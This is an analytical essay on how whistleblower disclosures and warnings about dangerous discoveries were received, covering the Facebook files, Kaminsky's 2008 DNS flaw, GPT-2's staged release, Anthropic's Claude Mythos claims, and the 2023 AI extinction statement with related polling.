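Morning Consult polled Americans soon after Haugen's Senate testimony. *Facebook's Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021) reports that 60% said Facebook did not do enough to protect users, and 68% favoured a law making it disclose its internal research. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures can't show that she changed anyone's mind.

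Small differences between questions can also produce large differences in the answers. In a November 2021 CNN poll, 76% of Americans said Facebook made society worse and 13% said it had no effect, according to *Three out of four adults think Facebook is making society worse* (Edwards-Levy and Agiesta). In a *Washington Post* poll that month, 56% said its impact on society was negative and a third chose "neither positive nor negative", according to *Americans widely distrust Facebook, TikTok and Instagram with their data, poll finds* (The Nation, Thailand, 2021).

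Pollsters did repeat two questions about large technology companies in general:

| Share of Americans who | Before the disclosures | After the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted government to regulate major technology companies more | 51% (2018), 47% (June 2020), 56% (April 2021) | 44% (spring 2022), 51% (February 2024) |
| Did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for users | 29% (March 2019) | 38% (November 2021) |

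The first row combines Axios' *Survey* (2021), Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S* and Anderson's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024). Support for regulation had risen before Haugen came forward, but it was 12 points lower about seven months after her testimony. It fell most among conservative Republicans, from 59% to 35%. Nearly all of them thought that social media sites censored political views, and Elon Musk was then considering buying Twitter and promising looser rules. The disclosures probably didn't cause the fall, but they evidently didn't produce a lasting rise. Answers to CNN's question show a loss of trust, but over almost three years that also included the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

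Facebook's popularity appears to have declined gradually in Piacenza's figures. Its net favourability, the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one, had already fallen from 40 points in 2016 to 20 by the time Haugen testified. Only about half of Americans had heard at least some news of her allegations, while two-thirds had heard about an outage that took Facebook's services offline that week.

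Reading about a corporate scandal can change what people want from government. In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica affair. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and the salience of the issue, and anger accounted for part of the increase in support. The experimenters ensured that participants saw the coverage, but a whistleblower can't ensure that the public will.

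Party loyalty could also weaken the effect of Haugen's evidence. Berezin's *Regulating Facebook*, a message-testing study done with a political fund, found that portraying her as a Democratic operative reduced Republicans' support for stricter regulation. Messages that appealed to conservative values, or came from a Republican senator, reversed the effect. Opponents could discourage people from acting on her documents by attacking her, even though the documents did not depend on her politics. In early 2023, trust in Meta (formerly Facebook) rose by 8 points among Republicans and fell by 5 among Democrats after the company said it would let Donald Trump return to its platforms, according to Morning Consult's *Facebook Favorability Slightly Improves Following Announcement That Trump's Ban Will End* (2023).

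### Hearings, laws and settlements

Congress reacted quickly but didn't agree on a law. A Senate subcommittee questioned Facebook's head of safety on 30 September 2021 and heard from Haugen the next week. In December she told a House subcommittee that the company had paid for its profits "with our safety and security" (Haugen, 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*).

That October, House Democrats proposed making platforms liable when their personalised recommendations promoted content that caused serious harm. Industry groups replied that companies might then rely on cruder measures of popularity, which could spread more bad content. Legislators could believe every document and still find this persuasive, because it was an argument about the remedy. The bill lapsed. The two senators who had asked Facebook for its research, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids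 Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a package containing a later version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the full House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

European and British lawmakers had drafted laws to regulate online platforms before Haugen went public. In December 2020, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Haugen told the European Parliament in November 2021 that the act could become a gold standard if it kept its strongest transparency rules, and negotiators reached agreement the following April, according to Wemoral's *Frances Haugen the Facebook whistleblower who leaked the files*. Britain published a draft of its Online Safety Act in May 2021. Haugen gave evidence to the committee examining it that October, and it became law two years later. She may have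 strengthened the case for particular provisions, but both laws would probably have passed without her.

In 2021, the SEC declined to tell CBS News whether it was investigating. Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen files more complaints with SEC*.

State attorneys general have had more visible results. They could use existing consumer protection law, so they did not have to wait for Congress. A bipartisan group of them opened an investigation in November 2021, and in 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it had deliberately designed features that addict children and hidden this from the public. Ortutay reported in August 2026 that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states (*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*,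 2026). She wrote that the investigation had followed newspaper reports, beginning with the *Journal*'s in 2021. Also in August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

Haugen deserves at most part of the credit for the $17 billion settlement. The states spent years on their own investigation and also accused Meta of illegally collecting data on children under 13. The parties settled about a week into the trial, so the jury never decided whether Instagram had harmed anyone.

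Under the proposed terms, Meta would cap the time children can spend on its platforms each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. The leaked documents raise doubts about limiting "like" counts. Facebook had tested hiding them in an experiment called Project Daisy, which outside researchers later examined in *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). Employees told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall well-being. Executives still recommended offering the option, because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

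## Dangerous findings announced with the details withheld: a 2008 internet flaw, GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Publishing Facebook's internal slides embarrassed the company but put nobody in danger. Publishing the evidence for some other discoveries would be dangerous. Someone who finds a way to hijack internet traffic can't prove it in public without teaching criminals the method, so they need another way to be believed until others fix the flaw.

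### Dan Kaminsky and the internet's address book

On 8 July 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, announced a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as a bank's web address into the numbers computers use to find one another. He gave no details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his talk at a security conference on 6 August. According to CircleID, an internet news site, he wanted to press companies and internet providers to update their software while "keeping the bad guys in the dark".

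The flaw was in the design of DNS, not in one company's product. When a user types a site's name, the internet provider's server asks another server for the matching numeric address and stores the answer for later users. An attacker whose forged answer arrives before the real one can send those users to a fake site, even though they typed the right name. The forgery has to carry the same identification number as the question, but there were only 65,536 possibilities. An attacker who guessed wrong used to have to wait a long time to try again, because the server would have stored the genuine answer. Kaminsky had found a way to keep guessing without waiting.

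The patch made servers vary a second number, the port, which a forgery also had to match. That raised the number of combinations to about a billion. The patch made attacks much harder but did not change the underlying design.

Kaminsky had spent months preparing the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* describes a secret meeting at Microsoft's campus that March, where some attendees had flown in without knowing what the bug was. Coordinators then contacted roughly 150 suppliers of DNS software and equipment, and major suppliers released their patches together on the day of the announcement.

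Some specialists still suspected that Kaminsky had repackaged old work. In a message headed *Re: Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, Hoffman (2008) pointed out that since January 2007 engineers had been openly circulating a draft on making DNS harder to forge, but he credited Kaminsky with getting the problem fixed. David Dagon, a DNS researcher who knew the details, replied to the doubters that the world's suppliers would hardly have patched at the same time for no reason.

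Kaminsky also had his claim verified privately. He explained the flaw by telephone to his most vocal critic, Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, and within two days of the announcement Ptacek had publicly withdrawn his criticism.

Briefing a critic made the check much more informative. A listener might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the flaw is real and serious. If a friend of the researcher would vouch for the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the friend's endorsement raises the listener's belief only to 25%. An expert who has already scoffed in public would look foolish for changing his mind, so he might vouch for a false claim only 2% of the time. If he would still vouch for a true one 90% of the time, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 45 and raises the listener's belief to 83%.

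The briefing also led to a leak. On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess about the flaw. Matasano, which knew the real details, confirmed on its blog that he was right. The firm soon took the post down, but copies had spread, and eWeek reported that Ptacek apologised, saying the firm had "dropped the ball". Each additional verifier adds to this risk. If each independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten verifiers and 64% with fifty.

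The secret lasted 13 days instead of 29. CircleID's chronology (2008) dates the first published attack code to 23 July and reports of possible first attacks to 28 July. Two days later, the creator of one attack fell victim to it himself. In *Black Ops 2008*, Kaminsky (2008) said that the first person to work out the flaw independently needed only about two days, although most of those who knew kept quiet while others patched. By his account, the effort protected hundreds of millions of users. Nobody can observe the attacks it prevented, but the suppliers had at least given everyone a patch two weeks before attackers could copy published code.

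It also helped that Kaminsky's request, like the biologists' in 1974, was specific. A company could install the patch without understanding the flaw, and if he had been wrong, the company would have wasted only some effort.

### GPT-2 and a danger nobody could demonstrate

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues text by predicting what comes next). OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to spread fake news, spam and disinformation, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

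An expert who heard Kaminsky's method, even over the phone, could tell whether the attack worked. OpenAI's claim was harder to check because, although an expert who tried GPT-2 could judge how fluent it was, the danger depended on whether spammers and propagandists would find it worth using. OpenAI had no undisclosed proof that they would. Its warning was a forecast about other people's behaviour, closer to the biologists' letter of 1974 than to Kaminsky's announcement.

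OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the gaps between versions left time to study risks and benefits. The first version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the August version had 774 million. OpenAI said then that it planned to release the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in a few months, but that misuse of the August version or a finding by one of its research partners might change the plan. Outsiders therefore knew roughly when the warning would lapse and what might extend it, information that nonspecific warnings seldom include.

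Critics objected more to the publicity than to the caution. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had also released a language model in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to set them.

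OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat. The finding counts somewhat against the warning, since people could have misused the smaller versions and apparently did not. It doesn't show what they would have done with the full model had it been released in February.

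Withholding GPT-2 may also have slowed work on defenses against its misuse. OpenAI found that software for detecting machine-written text became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models, but outsiders could not generate text with the largest model while OpenAI withheld it. Kaminsky's silence gave suppliers' customers time to install a fix, but GPT-2 had no comparable fix, so the purpose of the delay was less clear.

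### Claude Mythos and sealed evidence

Clark later helped found Anthropic, which faced a similar decision in April 2026 over a far more capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the consequences could be "severe" if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. It gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their code before similar models became common.

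Outsiders could check very little of this on the first day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave technical details of a few bugs that maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and Carlini and his colleagues acknowledged that keeping them secret made some claims "difficult to verify".

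In the meantime, Anthropic published hashes of bug reports and exploits it was keeping secret. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash. Anthropic promised to reveal each document no later than 135 days after telling the software's maintainer about the bug. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that the document had not changed.

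A hash proves that a document existed, but not that its contents are true. To judge the reports' quality, readers had to rely on professional reviewers paid by Anthropic, who had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by flyingpenguin, criticized the 244-page document accompanying the model for lacking a list of publicly registered vulnerabilities, a breakdown by severity and a false-alarm rate.

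The British government ran its own tests of the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

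The institute, which had its own expertise and no product to sell, privately verified the model's general skill but not the thousands of secret bugs. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the institute said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In May a newer version completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

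### What outsiders could check later

Evidence about the bugs themselves arrived over the following months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported in May that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real, and confirmed that 1,094 of the real ones (69%) were high or critical. The April figure of 89% now looks too favorable, though it may have come from a different mix of reports.

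Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided more independent support. While testing Claude Mythos, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Every fix takes Mozilla's engineers time, so the company has little reason to fix bugs that aren't real.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a less impressive experience. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in their heavily checked code and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools he already had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) set this result beside the other public evidence and separated two claims that most coverage had merged:

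- **Exploiting known flaws.** Across about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measured this skill, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.
- **Finding new flaws.** Registered high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so companies were also searching much harder. One startup said that small, freely available models could recognise several of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased.

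The second point matters for the decision to restrict the model. Suppose Mythos found 1,000 bugs and existing models could have found 900 of them with the same effort. Anthropic's count would be accurate, but withholding Mythos would prevent much less harm than the count suggests, because attackers could already find most of the bugs. A patch confirms that a bug is real but doesn't show which other models could have found it.

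According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, using Mythos and other Claude models. Outside firms had judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported vulnerabilities, about 12%. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down, so the low number of patches doesn't show that the other reports are false. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review and warned that these might include false alarms.

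The dashboard also lists dozens of publicly registered vulnerabilities by name, in software such as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, which largely answers the complaint about the missing list. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries on display in the dashboard's ledger of 7,349 hashes. This guards against a company publishing hashes of a thousand guesses, revealing the fifty that turned out well and quietly dropping the others. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public. A sceptic should trust only a date that an outsider's saved copy confirms.

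### How critics and governments responded

The security writer Bruce Schneier's essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called Anthropic's restriction "evidence of seriousness", but objected that a private company was choosing which critical systems to defend first. It also argued that 50 selected companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. In June, when Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access, The Next Web reported that researchers outside the programme still could not test the company's claims.

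Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's announcement as "fear-based marketing". Not long afterwards, Fast Company Middle East noted, OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own. This is weaker evidence of the danger than Ptacek's retraction, because OpenAI might have copied a restriction that had brought its competitor good publicity. But Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already preparing a limited release, which makes simple imitation less likely.

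Governments could respond without judging anyone's motives. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. The AI Security Institute used its results to urge British organisations to take precautions that would have been sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated, such as installing updates promptly, controlling who has access to their systems and keeping thorough logs.

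### HAWK: the same model and a published attack

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic made a claim that experts could check straight away. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours using about $100,000 of computing.

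Anthropic could publish the details without endangering anyone because nobody was relying on HAWK yet. The attack roughly halves the block size, a measure of how hard an attacker's main calculation is. The work grows exponentially with block size, so halving the block size reduces the work to about its square root. A key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

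When The Hacker News (2026) first reviewed the claim, it found no independent reproduction of the attack. Later on 29 July, the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the competition, against its own interest. The team had been best able to find a mistake in the attack and had the strongest reason to look for one. Other cryptographers could judge the work too. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist's blog, discussed it the next day alongside a second result, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and described the two as "very different in quality".

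This verdict came quickly partly because the details were open and partly because cryptographers can check a mathematical argument at a desk. Nobody can check in a day whether releasing a hacking tool would disrupt economies. The episode gave listeners a reason to take Anthropic's undetailed claims about Mythos more seriously, because a company that had exaggerated the model's abilities in April would have been less likely to produce such a result in July. It did little to support the forecast that wider access would have severe consequences.

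### The argument that the warnings are marketing

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling customers that the product is powerful. Serazio, who studies media, sums up the implied message in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". His argument doesn't require anyone to lie, since a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement for companies hoping to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations.

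Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) focuses on investors. It argues that a technology that could destroy humanity seems important enough to deserve a large share of society's resources, and that talk of extinction also draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also sees predictions of transformative AI as central to how companies raise money. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, thought that frightening customers was no problem for a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

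Another version of the argument concerns regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that warnings about the future made discrimination and deepfakes look minor while European lawmakers were negotiating rules on them. The same warnings let companies suggest that only they could control what they had built. Other critics suspect that large companies want rules so expensive to follow that smaller rivals can't compete.

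These versions lead to different predictions. A company that wants to avoid rules on its current products should welcome debate about the distant future but oppose binding law. A company that wants to burden its rivals should support binding law, as long as it can afford to comply. Critics who use both arguments can explain any position the company takes, which makes their theory hard to test.

Newport's June 2026 opinion piece in the *New York Times*, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, objects to the companies' conduct more than their motive. He defines "doom trolling" as frightening the public about a technology while continuing to build it. The piece observes that the Mythos announcement caused great fear but also strengthened Anthropic's reputation as the safety-conscious developer. By then, Anthropic had released a version with added safeguards for general use, only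 about two months after calling the original too dangerous.

### The reply, and what would settle it

Defenders of the companies reply that the warnings go against the companies' own interests, because they invite regulation and may repel customers and staff. In late 2024 the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, tested the theory that such warnings are marketing by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. If talk of extinction were good for business, most of them should have been warning of it too. Among serving leaders, only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI might end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had all played down the danger.

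Zuckerberg's private behaviour is more telling than his public remarks. According to a book cited in the newsletter, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. He reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were putting the world at risk. At least one executive with a lot to lose evidently thought such warnings were bad for the industry.

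The survey is weaker evidence about the companies that do warn. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and gains nothing from seeming more careful than the others, whereas Anthropic competes partly on its reputation for safety. Warnings could therefore be good marketing for Anthropic even if they would be bad marketing for Nvidia. The newsletter also found that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had become more optimistic in public as their companies grew. Sincere executives might do this because of pressure from investors or because they changed their minds. A reader commented that executives who had used fear to attract money might also do it once they no longer needed that tactic.

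The companies' success in raising money isn't strong evidence that warnings attract investors either. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that they warn of catastrophe and then take in tens of billions of dollars. The warnings did not ruin them, but investors may have put money in because sales were rising, despite the warnings. An experiment could test this by describing the same product to investors or customers with and without a warning and comparing how much they would pay.

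The most useful evidence for deciding between the two explanations of a company's motives is what the company gives up. Anthropic lost some sales by restricting Mythos, and besides offering the free use, it donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. But the free use also gave large customers a reason to try the model, and Anthropic had announced what it would charge them afterwards. A company short of computing capacity would also lose little by limiting access to its most expensive model. The net sacrifice could have been large or close to zero, and only Anthropic's internal forecasts would show which.

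Internal documents could also show whether executives voice the same fears in private. The newsletter quotes an employee at one AI company who had discussed the question with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found the concern genuine, but outsiders can't verify this account from another insider. Such evidence is much stronger when outsiders can read what staff told their managers, as they could in Facebook's files.

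A company's lobbying is easier to observe. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules for AI, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against treating its warnings as a sincere request for regulation, though a company can fear a technology and still think a particular bill is bad. Consistent support for rules that would slow its own work, and not only its competitors', would be better evidence of sincerity.

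The content of a company's warnings also helps show whether they are advertising. A warning that its model could overpower humanity makes the product sound impressive, unlike a warning that the model gives wrong answers about medicines. A company that publishes both kinds of finding, and lets outside assessors report results it dislikes, is harder to dismiss as an advertiser. Timing might help as well, but only if someone counted every warning and compared the dates with share sales and product launches, because either side can easily pick examples that support its view. Amodei published his most optimistic essay in October 2024, which doesn't fit the theory that he uses fear to raise money, but a single essay is weak evidence.

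Even if we knew every motive behind a warning, we would not know whether the danger was real. In 2008, Kaminsky had a conference talk to promote, and interest in it grew each week he withheld the details. But the flaw was real, as Ptacek confirmed when he heard how it worked.

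## The 2023 statements on AI extinction risk and their measured effects

In May 2023, several of the best-known people in AI warned about systems that nobody had built yet. A briefing could not show whether they were right, whereas Dan Kaminsky's critic could check his claim because the flaw already existed.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of modern AI. At the start of May 2023 he announced that he had resigned from Google after more than a decade there. *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and that part of him regretted his life's work. He had not signed two open letters about AI that spring because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies before he resigned.

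Hinton cited only public evidence and declined to describe his last conversation with the head of Google's parent company. He had long thought that neural networks handled language worse than people do, but he changed his mind in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. He told Metz to compare AI five years earlier with AI now, "take the difference and propagate it forwards". Anyone could make that comparison, but it sets no date or threshold for judging the forecast wrong.

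The most informative part of Geoffrey Hinton's warning is that he had changed his mind, because someone who had always feared AI might have said the same thing whatever the new systems could do. His resignation from Google is weaker evidence, since at 75 he gave up fewer years of pay than a younger colleague would have, though publicly regretting his life's work was also a personal sacrifice. He also wrote on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly, so a listener could come to fear the technology more without trusting the company less.

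### A statement of 22 words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories working in AI, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the group confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed. The list also included a former president of Estonia and experts on pandemics and climate. Their signatures are little evidence about AI because they had no inside knowledge of it.

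Dan Hendrycks, the group's director, kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the particular risks or remedies could all sign. He told Roose that a list of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". In Meyer (2023), *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, he added that people "might object to small details" in a longer text. Such objections could greatly reduce the number of signatories. If each extra claim independently puts off a fifth of the people who would otherwise sign, 33% of them would still sign with five extra claims and 11% with ten.

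In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few came from the leading AI companies, and none of those companies announced a pause. The request was fairly exact, like that of the biologists in 1974, but most of the signatories, unlike the biologists, were asking other people to stop. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the May statement, which contained no technical detail and did not call for a pause.

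The brief 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority gave no probability, mechanism, evidence, date or remedy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both agree with it. Experts do differ that much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but some gave far higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

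Meyer thought the lack of detail suited the companies because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting their options. But a week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for nuclear energy. His signing a sentence that required nothing is therefore poor evidence for or against his sincerity.

The signatures did let outsiders verify one fact, that the heads of three leading companies were willing to sign a warning about extinction. Hendrycks called this a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such concerns only in private. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble gave the same purpose, to make severe risks easier to discuss. The number of names is less informative, because organisers showed the text to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, before it reached the companies,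 and some of the employees who signed may have done so because Hinton had.

### Politicians quote the sentence

A politician could read the whole statement aloud in ten seconds. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar* says the question of extinction reached "some surprising tables", including those of the White House and Downing Street.

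Politicians can easily quote a warning, so a better test is whether governments did anything they would not have done otherwise. Von der Leyen's Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but European governments had put such models on the agenda in 2022. In her speech, von der Leyen made a new but nonbinding request for an international panel of AI experts, similar to the one on climate change.

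The case for influence is stronger in Britain. Sunak announced the summit about a week after the statement appeared, and in the October speech he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos in 2026. A nonspecific warning may therefore have helped create a body that produces checkable evidence. But the government had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement. What they told him in private may have influenced him more than the statement they signed.

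In the speech that quoted the statement, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said Britain would not rush to regulate. The nonbinding declaration that 28 countries and the European Union issued at Bletchley mentioned "catastrophic" harm but not extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

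Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the CAIS statement, that the risks of advanced AI justified government intervention. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out there Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. People who are warned of a danger without being told how it would arise can substitute a more familiar danger. The CAIS statement made this particular misreading harder by using the word "extinction".

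Three signatories, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, testified to the same subcommittee in July. Amodei was more specific than the statement had been. He said that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks, and he described tests that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. That September, Blumenthal and a Republican colleague proposed licences for advanced AI, but Congress did not enact them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

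### What the polls recorded

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, happened to survey Americans a few weeks before the statement and again a few days after it. In April, about 71% said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. On 2–3 June, after Hinton's resignation, Altman's testimony and the statement, the figure was 68%. A randomly chosen respondent in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen respondent in April, where 50% would mean no change. By this measure, AI became barely more salient to the general public.

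Many people nevertheless agreed with the sentence when they saw it. In the June survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite two later polls with the same wording, in which 70% of American voters and roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. These polls can't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked the question before. Few people considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, however. In April, only 4% had picked it, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

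Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 23.4% of the people who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks. Others thought that different problems were more pressing. A warning that named a less extreme harm might have won over some of these people.

In a June survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An April survey used different categories and time limits, so the two can't show whether belief rose. Support for action was high before Hinton's warning and the statement. In April, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research, while 25%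 opposed it.

The polling company YouGov has tracked the fear of extinction for longer, by asking Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race:

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The figures come from YouGov (2023), its November 2023 poll, MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). The first poll preceded both Hinton's resignation and the statement. Three years later, concern was almost unchanged, with 18% very concerned, compared with 19% in the first poll. If the warnings of May 2023 raised concern, the increase had disappeared by November.

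The April 2023 poll is an imperfect baseline, however, because YouGov ran it days after the March letter, when warnings were already in the news. Concern may have been lower at the start of the year. Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around four points, so the fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% are probably real, but the smaller changes may not be. The recovery had begun by June 2025, and the polls can't separate the effect of warnings from that of better AI models, more use of them or worry about jobs.

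Answers to a similar question show how much wording and chance can shift such figures. In February 2026 YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should have been concerned as when the question named only AI. Rethink Priorities also criticised the word "concerned", because people might use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

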